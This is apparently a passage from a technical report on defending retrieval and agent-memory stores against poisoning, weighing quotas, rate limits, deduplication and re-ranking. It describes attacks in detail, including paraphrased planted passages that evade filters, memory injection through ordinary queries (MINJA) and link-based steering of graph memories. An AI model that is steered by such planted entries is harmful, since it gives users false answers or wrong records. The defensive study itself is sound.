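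Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result with one passage on MS MARCO to poor retrieval, because the retrieval score was below 30%. That score, F1, combines the share of top-k places held by planted passages with the share of planted passages that reach the top-k. With one planted passage and five places, F1 cannot exceed 33% even if the passage is retrieved every time, because it can fill only a fifth of the places. A score below 30% could therefore mean that the passage was often missing, or that it was retrieved for nearly nine questions in ten but did not change the model's answer.

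With five planted passages on MS MARCO, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time when k, the number of retrieved passages, was 5, and 82% of the time when k was 10. The rate fell because at least five of the ten passages were clean, which Wang and colleagues call dilution.

### What happens when the store holds more correct text

How many entries an attacker needs also depends on how much correct text is competing with them. The benchmark tested this by adding texts that contain the correct answers to its stores, in a medium and a large version. These are the success rates with GPT-4o-mini, again using the second version of CorruptRAG:

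| Attack and question set | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG, MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The extra text weakens both effects of volume. In the original Natural Questions store, the top five texts for most questions included only one correct text, which left room for planted ones. The expanded stores contain more correct texts very close to the question, so fewer planted ones reach the top five. PoisonedRAG's five texts took an average of 4.8 of the top five places in the original store, 2.4 after the medium expansion and about one after the large one. The planted texts that still reached the top five also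 appeared alongside more correct texts.

Retrieval accounts for only part of the fall. On Natural Questions after the medium expansion, CorruptRAG held slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG (about 2.0 compared with 2.4), but it succeeded on 50% of questions, compared with 11% for PoisonedRAG. The difference must come largely from what the texts contained. The earlier CorruptRAG experiments showed a similar gap with one planted text per question. When the researchers supplied more correct text as a defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from about 96% to 80%.

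This also helps explain why CorruptRAG worked about as well at k = 30 as at k = 5. In the benchmark's tests on the original Natural Questions store, which held few correct passages, a larger k mostly added irrelevant ones that didn't contradict the planted text. On the expanded stores, a larger k retrieved more planted texts but also more correct answers, so most attacks became no more effective.

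Extra correct text isn't always available, because many facts, such as a listed price or a policy announced this morning, have only one natural source. For questions about these facts, the number of documents an attacker must insert will be closer to the number for the original stores than for the expanded ones. A quota can also weaken the protection from correct text if it stops honest writers from adding pages that confirm the right answer.

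### What a cap of one, three or five would have changed

Suppose each attacker has one account, and a quota caps the total number of entries from that account. The table shows how often an attack on one chosen question would succeed under three caps, based on the studies above. "No lower" means that the attacker can add one document and leave the rest of the allowance unused.

| Attack | Cap of one | Cap of three | Cap of five |
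|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, original stores | 84–98% | No lower | No lower |
| *ToxicRAG* | 61–91% | No lower | No lower |
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Not stated | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, MS MARCO | About 30% | Between the two | Over 90% |
| He, building regulations | 13% | 16% | 24% |

A cap of five would not have changed any of these results, because none of the attacks used more than five entries per question. It would also have done little against Solanki and colleagues' attacker, who gained almost nothing after the fifth rule. It would have limited Pathak and Sharma's attacker to about half of the ten places. It is unclear whether that would have prevented the wrong answer, since no clean document in their store contradicted the invented code.

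A cap of three would have cut the success rate on building regulations from 24% to 16%, and a cap of one would have cut it to 13%. On MS MARCO, a cap of one would have cut Wang and colleagues' success rate from over 90% to about 30%, the largest benefit in the table. Neither cap would have affected CorruptRAG or ToxicRAG. A cap low enough to reduce the harm from volume is also impractical, because one ordinary document can take up more than five entries.

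These figures are for one question, but a quota counts a writer's entries across all questions. The *ToxicRAG* experiments planted 100 documents to attack 100 questions, and PoisonedRAG at its usual strength would have needed 500. With a cap of five, an attacker could target five questions with one document each, or one question with all five. At He's average rates, the first approach would produce about 0.67 wrong answers (5 × 13%), compared with 0.24 for the second.

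Even if a per-account write quota cannot protect a question the attacker has chosen, it can limit how many questions one account attacks. The limit is weaker when a single entry is retrieved for many questions. For example, one planted rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands.

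## Copies, paraphrases and the limits of deduplication

Deduplication recognises when several uploads to a store are the same text, keeps one and discards the rest. It can reduce a flood to a single entry without a quota, but how well it works depends on how much the attacker's entries differ. Exact duplicates match character for character. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, like a news agency story that two papers print with different first lines. Paraphrases make the same claim in different words.

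Exact duplicates are easy to find. A program computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and deletes any text whose hash matches an earlier one. Zou and colleagues tried this against their own PoisonedRAG attack, and the success rate did not change on any of the three question sets. A language model had written each planted text separately, so no two had the same hash. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats ignoring paraphrases as a strength, because the filter can't delete a passage that only resembles another.

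### Measuring how alike two texts are

To find near-duplicates, a filter needs a score for how alike two texts are and a threshold above which it treats them as the same. One common score is token Jaccard overlap, which compares the sets of words in the two texts:

Jaccard overlap = (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text)

Here are three sentences that might appear on the shop's help pages:

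1. The shop accepts laptop returns for 30 days.
2. The shop accepts laptop returns for 90 days.
3. Customers have 30 days to send a laptop back.

Sentences 1 and 2 share seven of their nine distinct words, an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. Sentences 1 and 3 share only "laptop", "30" and "days" out of 14 distinct words, an overlap of 3/14, or 0.21. A filter with a threshold of 0.60 would therefore treat sentences 1 and 2 as copies, although they contradict each other, and fail to link sentence 1 with sentence 3, which agrees with it. If the shop really did extend its returns period from 30 days to 90, the filter might discard the new policy as a copy of the old one.

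Some filters compare runs of consecutive words, called shingles, instead of single words. With five-word shingles, the overlap between sentences 1 and 2 falls to 2/6, or 0.33, because changing one word alters every shingle that contains it. In a long document, a single change lowers the overlap much less.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a five-word filter with a threshold of 0.6 on 200 news articles. They first edited each article as a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. The filter linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. They then had three language models reword the same articles, and the filter linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

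The other common score is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. It can detect a paraphrase, but honest passages about the same subject also score highly, so the threshold has to separate passages with the same meaning from those that only share a subject.

### Six copies and six paraphrases

Lee and Kim built their benchmark to study this difference. In it, five models each read six planted passages alongside four others. The benchmark has 3,145 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For 2,982 of them, a group of six planted passages passed a check by a second language model. They call these groups "polymorphic", meaning that the six passages support the same false answer in varied wording. For 500 of the questions, they also made "monomorphic" groups, in which the six passages are nearly identical. They ran both kinds of group through the same filters.

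| Filter | Threshold | Copied groups caught | Varied groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Jaccard | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding cosine | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding cosine | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding cosine | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The Jaccard result follows largely from how the groups were made. The copies had an average overlap of about 1.00, and no pair of varied passages in the released benchmark exceeded 0.60. The test therefore shows that a word-overlap filter misses groups with low word overlap, but it provides little evidence of how much overlap a typical attacker's passages have. Lee and Kim place earlier attacks such as PoisonedRAG somewhere between the copies and the varied passages.

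The embedding results are more informative. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter catches most of the varied groups and flags 1.8% of legitimate pairs. These rates are not directly comparable, because the table counts attacks by group and false alarms by pair, and a group of six passages contains 15 pairs. An honest writer with many passages on one topic also has many pairs. If the hydrologist with thirty papers contributed only one passage from each, there would be 435 pairs, and the filter would flag about eight of them at 0.95 and about 53 at 0.90. The true numbers could well be higher, since thirty papers about one small aquifer are probably more alike than the benchmark's same-topic pairs.

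Metales and colleagues found a similar trade-off in news. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a comparison set, made up mostly of separate reports on the same or similar events. At that setting, three recent embedding models caught between 61% and 75% of one model's rewrites, while the five-word filter caught 6%. A test that measured what share of the names, dates and figures in the later article were missing from the earlier one caught 91%, or 74% when the rewrites were meant to look like independent reporting. It caught only 17% of articles that human journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

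### What repetition does to the answer

A filter that catches only copies would still be useful if copies did most of the damage. To test whether they do, Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B the usual six planted passages and four others for each of the 500 questions, once with copies as the planted passages and once with varied ones. This setup, which they call "forced exposure", skips the retriever, so any difference in the answers has to come from the passages themselves. They sorted every answer into four categories.

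| Planted passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Refusal | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six varied passages | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The varied passages produced the attacker's answer more than five times as often as the copies did. The gap is 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4), so chance is unlikely to explain it.

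The copies still did harm. With six copies among the ten passages, 83.6% of the answers were not correct. Some of those questions would have gone wrong anyway, since the same model failed on 53% to 57% of the full benchmark with nothing planted. The attack success rate counts only 4.0% of answers.

The categories also distinguish models with similar attack success rates. In the full benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B both gave the attacker's answer to 21% of questions under forced exposure. Qwen refused 36% of the questions and gave other wrong answers to 24%, while GPT-OSS refused 20% and gave other wrong answers to 41%. Part of the difference is an artefact, because a length limit cut off 14% to 23% of GPT-OSS's outputs and the scoring counted these as wrong answers. The difference still matters because users can recognise a refusal but may not notice a confident wrong answer.

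The model may have taken six differently worded passages for six independent sources, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Six identical passages might look like a fault in the system, which would explain some of the refusals. The quality of the passages could also matter, because a varied group has six chances to include a persuasive passage, while six copies of one text have only one. Lee and Kim checked 100 varied groups by hand and found that 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer.

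Scoring may also be a cause. An answer counts for the attacker only if it exactly matches the recorded false answer, and Lee and Kim had to correct the recorded answer for about a third of the groups in an earlier version of the benchmark. If any mismatches remained among the copied groups, successful attacks would have been counted as "other wrong answer", the largest category for copies.

The comparison also used only one model, which had itself checked the planted passages, and only one mix of six planted passages and four others. An operator can't learn from it what would happen with two planted passages, which is what a strict quota might leave.

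### Whether models count rewordings as separate sources

Metales and colleagues tested this more directly by asking four models whether 80 false claims were true. They wrote the claims about invented people so that the models would have no prior knowledge of them. For each claim, the models saw one news report, three identical reports from different outlets, or three differently worded reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings |
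|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims when the wording varied, as Lee and Kim's result would suggest. Llama accepted fewer, and for phi4 the difference was too small to be reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so repetition could add little. Copies were also far more persuasive to the two smaller models than they were in Lee and Kim's experiment, possibly because no passage in this test contradicted the claims.

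Outlet names also mattered. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when all three came from one. This suggests that some models respond to signs of separate origin even when the text is identical.

How much six agreeing passages should count depends on whether their errors are related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula from earlier statistical work. If k sources have errors that follow a bell curve, with the same spread and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, together they are worth

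k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent sources. Six sources with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) are worth six. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. An attacker's six passages all repeat one invented claim, so they belong at the ρ = 1 end however they are worded.

Some current models can apply this reasoning. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and stated in the prompt which reports shared a source and how closely they were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the mathematically correct answer, and whether an added repeat was a copy or a paraphrase made almost no difference. Other models overcounted. When three reports from one source should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as about 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 as 5.5.

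But those prompts contained information that a retrieval system often doesn't have. When Shao and colleagues described the relationship between reports only in words, without the exact numbers, Opus matched the correct answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. A typical retrieval prompt contains even less information. The model usually can't work out the origin from the passages either, because the same visible text can come from one source or several, as *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out. Two pages that both give 90 days might have one author, or two authors who each asked the shop.

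### Re-ranking for variety

Another approach leaves the store alone and changes which entries the model reads. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, picks results one at a time and penalises any candidate that resembles a result it has already picked. The first pick is the entry closest to the question. After that, each remaining candidate d gets the score

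λ × sim(d, question) − (1 − λ) × (highest sim between d and any entry already picked)

where sim is cosine similarity and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears and the result is the ordinary ranking. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes a fact-checking system, sets λ to 0.75 and picks 10 results from a candidate pool of 40. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) uses 0.6.

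Suppose the shop's chatbot uses λ = 0.75 and k = 3, and an attacker has planted three pages with a similarity of 0.95 to the laptop question. In an ordinary ranking they take all three places. With MMR, one planted page still comes first, and these are the scores for second place:

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the first pick | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page, if a copy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.463 |
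| Planted page, if reworded | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.488 |
| Shop's returns policy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| Laptop warranty | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.425 |

If the planted pages are copies, the returns policy takes second place and reaches the model. A second copy takes third place because it still scores higher than the warranty. If the planted pages are reworded so that their similarity to one another is 0.90, they take all three places, as they did without MMR. The penalty depends on how similar two embeddings are, so it is largest for exact copies and shrinks as the wording varies.

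Lowering λ increases the penalty. At λ = 0.5, the returns policy scores 0.05 and a reworded planted page 0.025, so the policy gets into the results. But the warranty page, which doesn't answer the question, also scores 0.05. The attacker's closest page stays first at any setting above zero, so MMR doesn't stop an attack that needs only one document.

Li, Guo and Xu tested an attack in which the planted passages were worded differently. It succeeded 58% of the time without a defence, and neither MMR nor deduplication by cosine similarity made much difference.

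MMR can also make results worse when nobody is attacking. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that it consistently lowered a standard measure of ranking quality in specialised collections. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) found that re-ranking for variety made answers worse when the candidates contained little repetition, but improved them when the candidates were repetitive and the question needed several pieces of evidence. One of their questions needed articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards, and on King George V. Ordinary ranking filled all five places with honours lists from different years. MMR at λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list but filled the other places with less relevant articles, such as one on Edward VII, and still missed George V.

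Two popular retrieval-augmented generation toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, include MMR but leave it off by default. Brouillette and colleagues propose selecting for variety only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs. That is sensible for honest repetition, but a question such as how long a customer has to return a laptop needs only one document. Their rule would therefore keep the ordinary ranking and would not stop a flood aimed at that question.

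### What a count of entries adds

A filter that recognised every paraphrase and kept only one would still leave the attacker with one passage. Li, Guo and Xu tested something close to this by grouping related passages in the results and keeping one representative from each suspicious group. The attack still succeeded 49% of the time, and accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 28%. In a separate test, they kept the question and the clean passages fixed and varied only the number of planted passages. The attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage, 54% with two and 58% with three, so a single passage already posed most of the danger in this set-up.

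A write quota of one entry would leave the attacker in the same position as perfect deduplication would, so it can't do better on a single question. Its advantage is that it counts every copy or paraphrase as an entry, so the operator doesn't need a similarity threshold and an attacker gains nothing by rewording.

A quota can also make an imperfect filter more useful. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepted a claim once two apparently separate sources had reported it. Their filter missed 8% of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy counted as a new source. With one original and ten copies, the chance that the filter misses at least one copy is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, if the misses are independent. A cap of three entries would allow the original and two copies, lowering the chance to 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. If the attacker paraphrases instead, this filter misses every version,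 and two entries are enough for the system to accept the claim.

A quota ignores wording, so it also doesn't distinguish repetition from new information. Metales and colleagues found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles, mostly because of shared agency stories and common ownership. An honest news archive would therefore fill part of its quota with reprints. The hydrologist's thirty papers would count as thirty documents even if each reported a different measurement. An attacker with six accounts, however, could upload one paraphrase from each without exceeding a cap of one per account.

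## What a write quota limits and what it has to count

A quota can limit how many entries a writer has in the store, how fast the writer adds them, or how many of them can appear in the results for one question. The last of these doesn't restrict what the writer stores. The arithmetic below assumes that the attacker has one account and that the store records who wrote each entry.

### Standing caps, rate limits and read-time caps

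A standing cap limits each writer to Q entries in the store at any time. Once a writer has Q entries, the store rejects any new entry until the writer deletes one.

A rate limit sets how fast a writer may add entries. A common form allows a burst of b entries at once and then r more per day. Over T days, one writer can therefore add at most

b + rT

entries. With b = 2 and r = 2, an attacker can have 2 entries at the start, 4 after one day and 10 after four days. If k = 10, that is enough to fill the results for one question.

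In a store that never deletes anything, a rate limit therefore delays a flood but does not prevent it. Sharma describes agent memory as append-only in normal operation, so this case is common. The delay helps only if somebody reviews new entries during those four days.

Deleting old entries limits how many a writer can have at once. If every entry expires after L days, all of a writer's current entries date from the last L days, so there are at most b + rL of them. With the same b and r and a 30-day expiry, the maximum is 62. To keep it below ten, entries would have to expire in less than four days, which is too short for a shop's returns policy.

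A read-time cap allows at most c entries from each writer into the results for a question, however many the store holds. The retriever goes down the ranking, skipping a writer's entries once it has taken c of them, until it has k results.

Google announced a similar limit for its search results in 2019, saying it would usually show no more than two pages from the same site among the top results. It would generally count subdomains as part of the site, and it allowed exceptions when more pages from one site seemed especially relevant. Someone who searches for a company by name, for example, probably wants several pages from that company. The shop's chatbot would need exceptions too, because the shop wrote most of the pages worth retrieving. But an attacker who took over an exempt account would face no limit.

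### What each limit allows for one question

An attacker can't hold more places than there are places, or more places than it has entries. This gives the following maximums:

| Limit | Most entries in the store | Most places in the top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Standing cap of Q | Q | min(k, Q) |
| Rate limit, after T days with no deletion | b + rT | min(k, b + rT) |
| Read-time cap of c | No maximum | min(k, c) |

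The attacker reaches these maximums only if its entries are close enough to the question to satisfy the displacement condition. If Q or c is smaller than k, the closest clean entries are certain to stay, because planted entries push clean ones out from the bottom of the ranking. A read-time cap of c protects the k − c closest clean entries against a single attacker.

In the earlier example, k = 5, the clean entries score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and three planted entries score 0.95. With no limit, the planted entries take three of the five places. With a read-time cap of one, the model receives one planted entry and the four best clean ones. The planted entry still ranks first, and attacks such as CorruptRAG need only one.

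A read-time cap also makes the retriever search further down the ranking. If N planted entries rank above all the clean ones, the retriever has to examine N + k − c entries to fill k places. For N = 1,000, k = 10 and c = 2, that is 1,008 entries. Many systems fetch a candidate pool of fixed size and apply further rules only to that pool. If the pool has 50 places, the attacker can fill all of them, and the cap then leaves only two entries, both planted.

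Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, measured something similar in Mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. Its graph search collects up to 100 stored relations, regardless of who wrote them, and then ranks them by their wording. For queries where the candidates exceeded that limit, adding one relation pushed the correct one out of the collected set 1% of the time, adding twenty did so 9% of the time, and adding a hundred did so half the time. The number of insertions matters here, so limiting how many relations each writer can add would help.

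A standing cap and a read-time cap therefore work better together. If no writer has more than Q entries and only one writer has more than c near the question, a pool of Q + k − c entries is always large enough. With Q = 24, k = 10 and c = 2, the pool needs only 32 entries.

### Why an honest allowance can exceed k

A single attacker could never fill all k places under a standing cap below k, but such a cap is too low for most honest work. The 10,000-token file from the earlier example becomes 24 entries, so a store that accepts it needs a cap of at least 24. With that cap and k = 10, an attacker can fill the results for two questions and have four entries left.

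The hydrologist in the earlier example needs 720 entries for thirty papers. An attacker with that allowance could put ten entries near each of 72 questions. A standing cap above k doesn't limit how many of the k places an attacker can take for any one question.

A read-time cap lets the hydrologist keep all 720 entries. With k = 5 and c = 2, the student who asks about the aquifer gets two passages from the hydrologist and three from other writers. If a second hydrologist disagrees in a single paper, that paper now has a good chance of reaching the model. But if nobody else has written about the aquifer, three unrelated passages replace useful ones from the hydrologist. An operator could let the retriever return fewer than k results when nothing else is close enough to the question, but the student would still be missing the three useful passages.

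### Files, chunks and edits

Suppose a writer uploads one file that the system splits into fifty chunks. The upload uses one unit of a quota on files but fifty units of a quota on entries. Entries are the right unit for limiting rank flooding, because each chunk competes separately for a place in the results. With files of this size, a cap of five files would allow 250 entries.

However, an entry count depends on how the operator splits documents. If OpenAI's default chunks didn't overlap, the 10,000-token file would become 13 entries instead of 24. An operator who changed this setting would also have to change the quota, or honest writers might suddenly exceed it.

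Counting tokens would avoid that problem but would let an attacker add many entries by keeping passages short. At the default settings, a fifty-chunk file contains about 20,000 tokens. A quota large enough for that file would also allow 200 planted passages of 100 tokens each, and each could be a separate entry.

Some agents' memory has no separate entries for a write quota to count. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, includes a defence that cuts each stored memory to 80 characters. It lists this defence as undefined for agents that keep their recent history as one running text, because that text has no separate entries. A cap on the number of entries would be undefined for the same reason.

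One false claim can also be split across several entries. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker makes three statements on separate occasions. The first is that there are two deployment environments, the second is that the new one is faster, and the third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. Each statement looks harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time. A cap of two entries would block this version of the attack if all three statements counted against the same allowance. But the benchmark lets planted content arrive as user input, tool output or a message from another agent. If the operator gives each route its own allowance, an attacker who can use all three has three allowances.

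A standing cap should count what the store holds now, so replacing one version of a page with another shouldn't use up any of the quota. A rate limit has to count edits as well as new pages. Otherwise, an attacker could add ten harmless pages over four days and later rewrite them all at once, and the limit would have delayed the harmless pages but not the flood. Counting edits does, however, slow down honest people who are correcting typos.

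Re-uploads can use up an allowance by accident, for example when an agent repeats a request that seemed to fail. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed specification for giving agents access to an application's tools, handles repeats with an idempotency key. The key identifies one intended write, so the server carries out that write only once even if the request arrives twice. A quota could use the same key to avoid counting the write twice.

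A nightly import from a wiki needs a permanent identifier for each page, so that today's version replaces yesterday's. Without one, a month of imports could leave thirty near-identical entries for a single page. These would use up an honest writer's quota and crowd the results, much as a flood would.

### Memories planted through conversation

Writes are harder to count when the writer never uploads anything. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that a user can plant entries in a shared agent memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, works on agents that save each question with the reasoning used to answer it, then retrieve similar past cases as examples to follow.

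One of the agents looked up hospital records. The attacker asked normal questions about one patient but added text that led the agent to look under a second patient's name. The agent saved its mistaken reasoning, even though the attacker never had access to the database. When another user later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved the saved cases, followed the same reasoning and looked up the wrong person.

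Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with 10 or 15 attack questions for each target. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions and repeated it for 76.8% of the victims' later questions. Current models may respond differently. The agents retrieved three, four or five past cases at a time, so the attacker had two to five times as many questions as it needed to fill one set of results.

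Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest questions but not the number of attack questions, so their results don't show what a small quota would achieve. As the honest questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one set of hospital records, but stayed above 80% on a second set and on a shopping site. A quota that lowered the attacker's share of a memory store might therefore help in some cases and do little in others. They also argue, without testing it, that several attackers working together could get round a rate limit.

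For a quota to work, the operator has to decide whose limit each memory counts toward. The agent performs the write, but if memories count toward the agent's limit, all its users share one quota. An attacker could then use it all up, and the agent could no longer store memories from anyone else.

Sharma tested a similar attack in which the agent wrote the false entry and gave it a valid cryptographic tag. The entry reached the candidate pool in all 150 trials, and without a defence the agent gave the attacker's answer in 65% of them. The tag covers the text, a session identifier and the time. An operator could use the tag to count entries per session, but a user can start another session, so the store has to record the user as well.

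Counting writes against the user's quota makes sense for MINJA, because the attacker is a user. It would be wrong when the attacker's text comes from a web page or an email. The attackers that Dash and colleagues study cannot act as users, so if one of them plants a memory through a web page, a per-user quota counts that write against the person who asked the agent to read the page.

Dash and colleagues separate what triggers a write from what determines its content, and a quota should usually charge the source of the content. If an email tells the agent to save a particular sentence, the quota should charge the email's sender. But an agent's summary of a long session may combine the user's words with three web pages and a tool's output. A cautious operator could charge every outside source the agent read in that session, but popular websites would quickly use up their allowance.

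The number of entries in such a summary is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because fifty repetitions of a claim may produce one entry. Dash and colleagues describe an attack that repeats a claim in many inputs so that the agent takes the repetition as a sign of importance and includes the claim in its summary.

One of the defences in *Trojan Hippo Bench* stops an agent from saving anything to memory for the rest of a session once it has used a tool that the operator marks as untrusted. This amounts to a quota of zero for any session that might contain an attacker's text, so the system doesn't have to decide whose quota a write counts against. The drawback is that an assistant that reads email all day would remember very little.

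### Changing the results without adding an entry

A writer can sometimes change the results without adding an entry, and counting entries does not reveal the change. Fei and colleagues found such attacks in graph memories, which store records (such as passages or facts) together with links between the people, places and things they mention. Several parties may write to the same graph. A chatbot's memory of a conversation, for example, includes both speakers' statements.

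A graph memory can use its links to decide which records the model reads. HippoRAG2, one of the systems tested, starts from the people and things named in the question, spreads a fixed total score along the links, and returns the records that receive the most. Anyone who can add a link can shift some of this score from one record to another, which Fei and colleagues call selection steering. The attacker's own records never appear in the results, so everything the model reads is authentic.

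They derive an estimate of how much score a new link redirects. Let π(s) be the score at a starting point s before the attack, let strength(s) be the total weight of its existing links, and let W be the weight of the new link. HippoRAG2 sends half of the score back to the starting points at each step, so a record that receives new links gains about

½ × sum over s of [ π(s) × W / (W + strength(s)) ]

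The record enters the results if this gain is larger than the gap between its score and the lowest score already there. In one example, the question had five starting points. Four had a score of about 0.001 and a strength of 3, and the fifth had a score of 0.012 and a strength of 20. Five links of weight 1 gave the wrong record a gain of ½ × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21), or about 0.00079. The gap was 0.00076, so the record took fifth place.

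Six links were enough to change the results for 32% to 50% of the queries that used the graph, depending on the collection. Making the links heavier soon stopped increasing the effect, because the fraction W / (W + strength(s)) can't exceed 1. A quota on links would therefore have to be lower than six to make much difference, and a legitimate document can easily create more links than that.

HippoRAG2 accepts only text and derives links from it, so the researchers also tested an attacker who added short passages. These passages changed the results for 36.5% of 200 queries without appearing in those results. A standing cap would count the passages, but a read-time cap would have nothing to remove.

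The most damaging test used Graphiti, another graph memory. One of its ranking options picks the ten facts mentioned in the most conversation turns or documents. If someone submits a fact that is already in the memory, Graphiti adds one to the existing fact's mention count instead of storing a second copy.

Fei and colleagues had one speaker in a two-person conversation resubmit some of the other speaker's facts, typically five per question, that were true but didn't answer the question. Resubmitting these facts raised their counts, which pushed the fact that did answer the question out of the top ten on 83% of questions. Of the 66 answers the model had previously got right, 70% became wrong, compared with 2% after harmless writes. The attack added no new facts to the memory, so a quota on entries would not have limited it.

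The 66 answers come from the 162 questions, out of 430, on which ten resubmissions were enough to displace the right fact, so they are not a random sample. If no other answers changed, the attack would have spoiled about 46 of the 430 answers. Counting mentions is also optional in Graphiti. Its default ranking combines keyword and embedding search, and adding links did not change its results on any of 135 targets. Ordinary vector search, like the shop's, ignores links, so this type of steering doesn't affect it.

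A new entry can also cause a stored fact to be marked as out of date. Graphiti marks a fact as expired when a new statement contradicts it. One sentence from the other speaker expired the right fact in 158 of 187 cases. In an application that searches only current facts, this made 64% of previously correct answers wrong. A quota of one entry would not have prevented it.

#### The own-records rule

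Fei and colleagues propose an own-records rule for links. When the system selects records for one party, a link added by anyone else counts only if it touches a record belonging to the person who added it. A speaker can link their own statement to a shared topic, but can't redirect score between two of the other speaker's statements. Similarly, a mention or expiry counts only if it comes from the party asking or from the person who wrote the fact.

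The store keeps every record, and the rule changes only which ones are selected. In the resubmission test, the rule left one answer wrong instead of 70% of them. It also did almost no harm when nobody was attacking. More than half of the 694 questions in the main test needed something the other speaker had said. Refusing all of that speaker's writes lowered the share of relevant records retrieved by 17.9 percentage points, while the own-records rule didn't lower it.

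Fei and colleagues prove that, for HippoRAG2's type of ranking, a writer who adds links under this rule can affect other people's records only in proportion to the score the writer's own records hold. The evidence for the other rankings is experimental. The rule also requires the memory to record who made every link and change, as well as who wrote each entry.

Once the rule is in place, the number of entries matters again. An attacker can still attach many of its own records to the topics in a question, so that they absorb score that would have reached the right record. When each planted record was attached to every starting point, the right record dropped out of the results and none of the attacker's records appeared in them on 0.7% of queries with 80 planted records, 1.7% with 320 and 2.4% with 1,280. A standing cap could complement the rule by keeping the number of planted records small.

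Fei and colleagues also tested a limit that resembles a quota, which caps the share of a topic's total link weight that any one writer may hold. With the cap at 25%, the right record stayed in the results on 58% of queries under one of six attacks, compared with 48% with no defence. The cap made almost no difference under another attack, and under the remaining four the right record stayed in the results slightly less often than with no defence. These results are less favourable than their conclusion that the cap weakens the attack without stopping it. The own-records rule kept the right record in the results on 59% of queries under all six attacks.

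### Limits on cost and limits on integrity

Products already have many limits on writing, but most of them protect a budget or keep a service running. OpenAI's limit of 300 upload requests a minute, for example, would let an attacker upload ten files in two seconds.

Zhu and colleagues require rate limits in their specification and recommend quotas for each tool and each tenant (customer organisation). They justify these mainly as protection against overload and expensive requests, though they also list rate limits among the controls for stolen credentials. A quota for a whole organisation would not stop one employee from flooding a store that its staff share.

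A limit on model calls can even weaken a defence. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a check in which a language model screens entries before the agent saves them. The system limits how often it calls this model, to stay within the provider's quota. If new entries arrive faster than the model can check them, the operator has to make them wait, or some will be saved unchecked.

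The same division appears in security guidance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a guide to threats against AI agents. For memory poisoning, the guide's summary table recommends checking content, isolating sessions, authenticating access, looking for anomalies and keeping snapshots so that an operator can undo changes. It recommends quotas and rate limits under a different threat, resource overload. In the guide's first example of memory poisoning, though, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false rule until an AI travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free.

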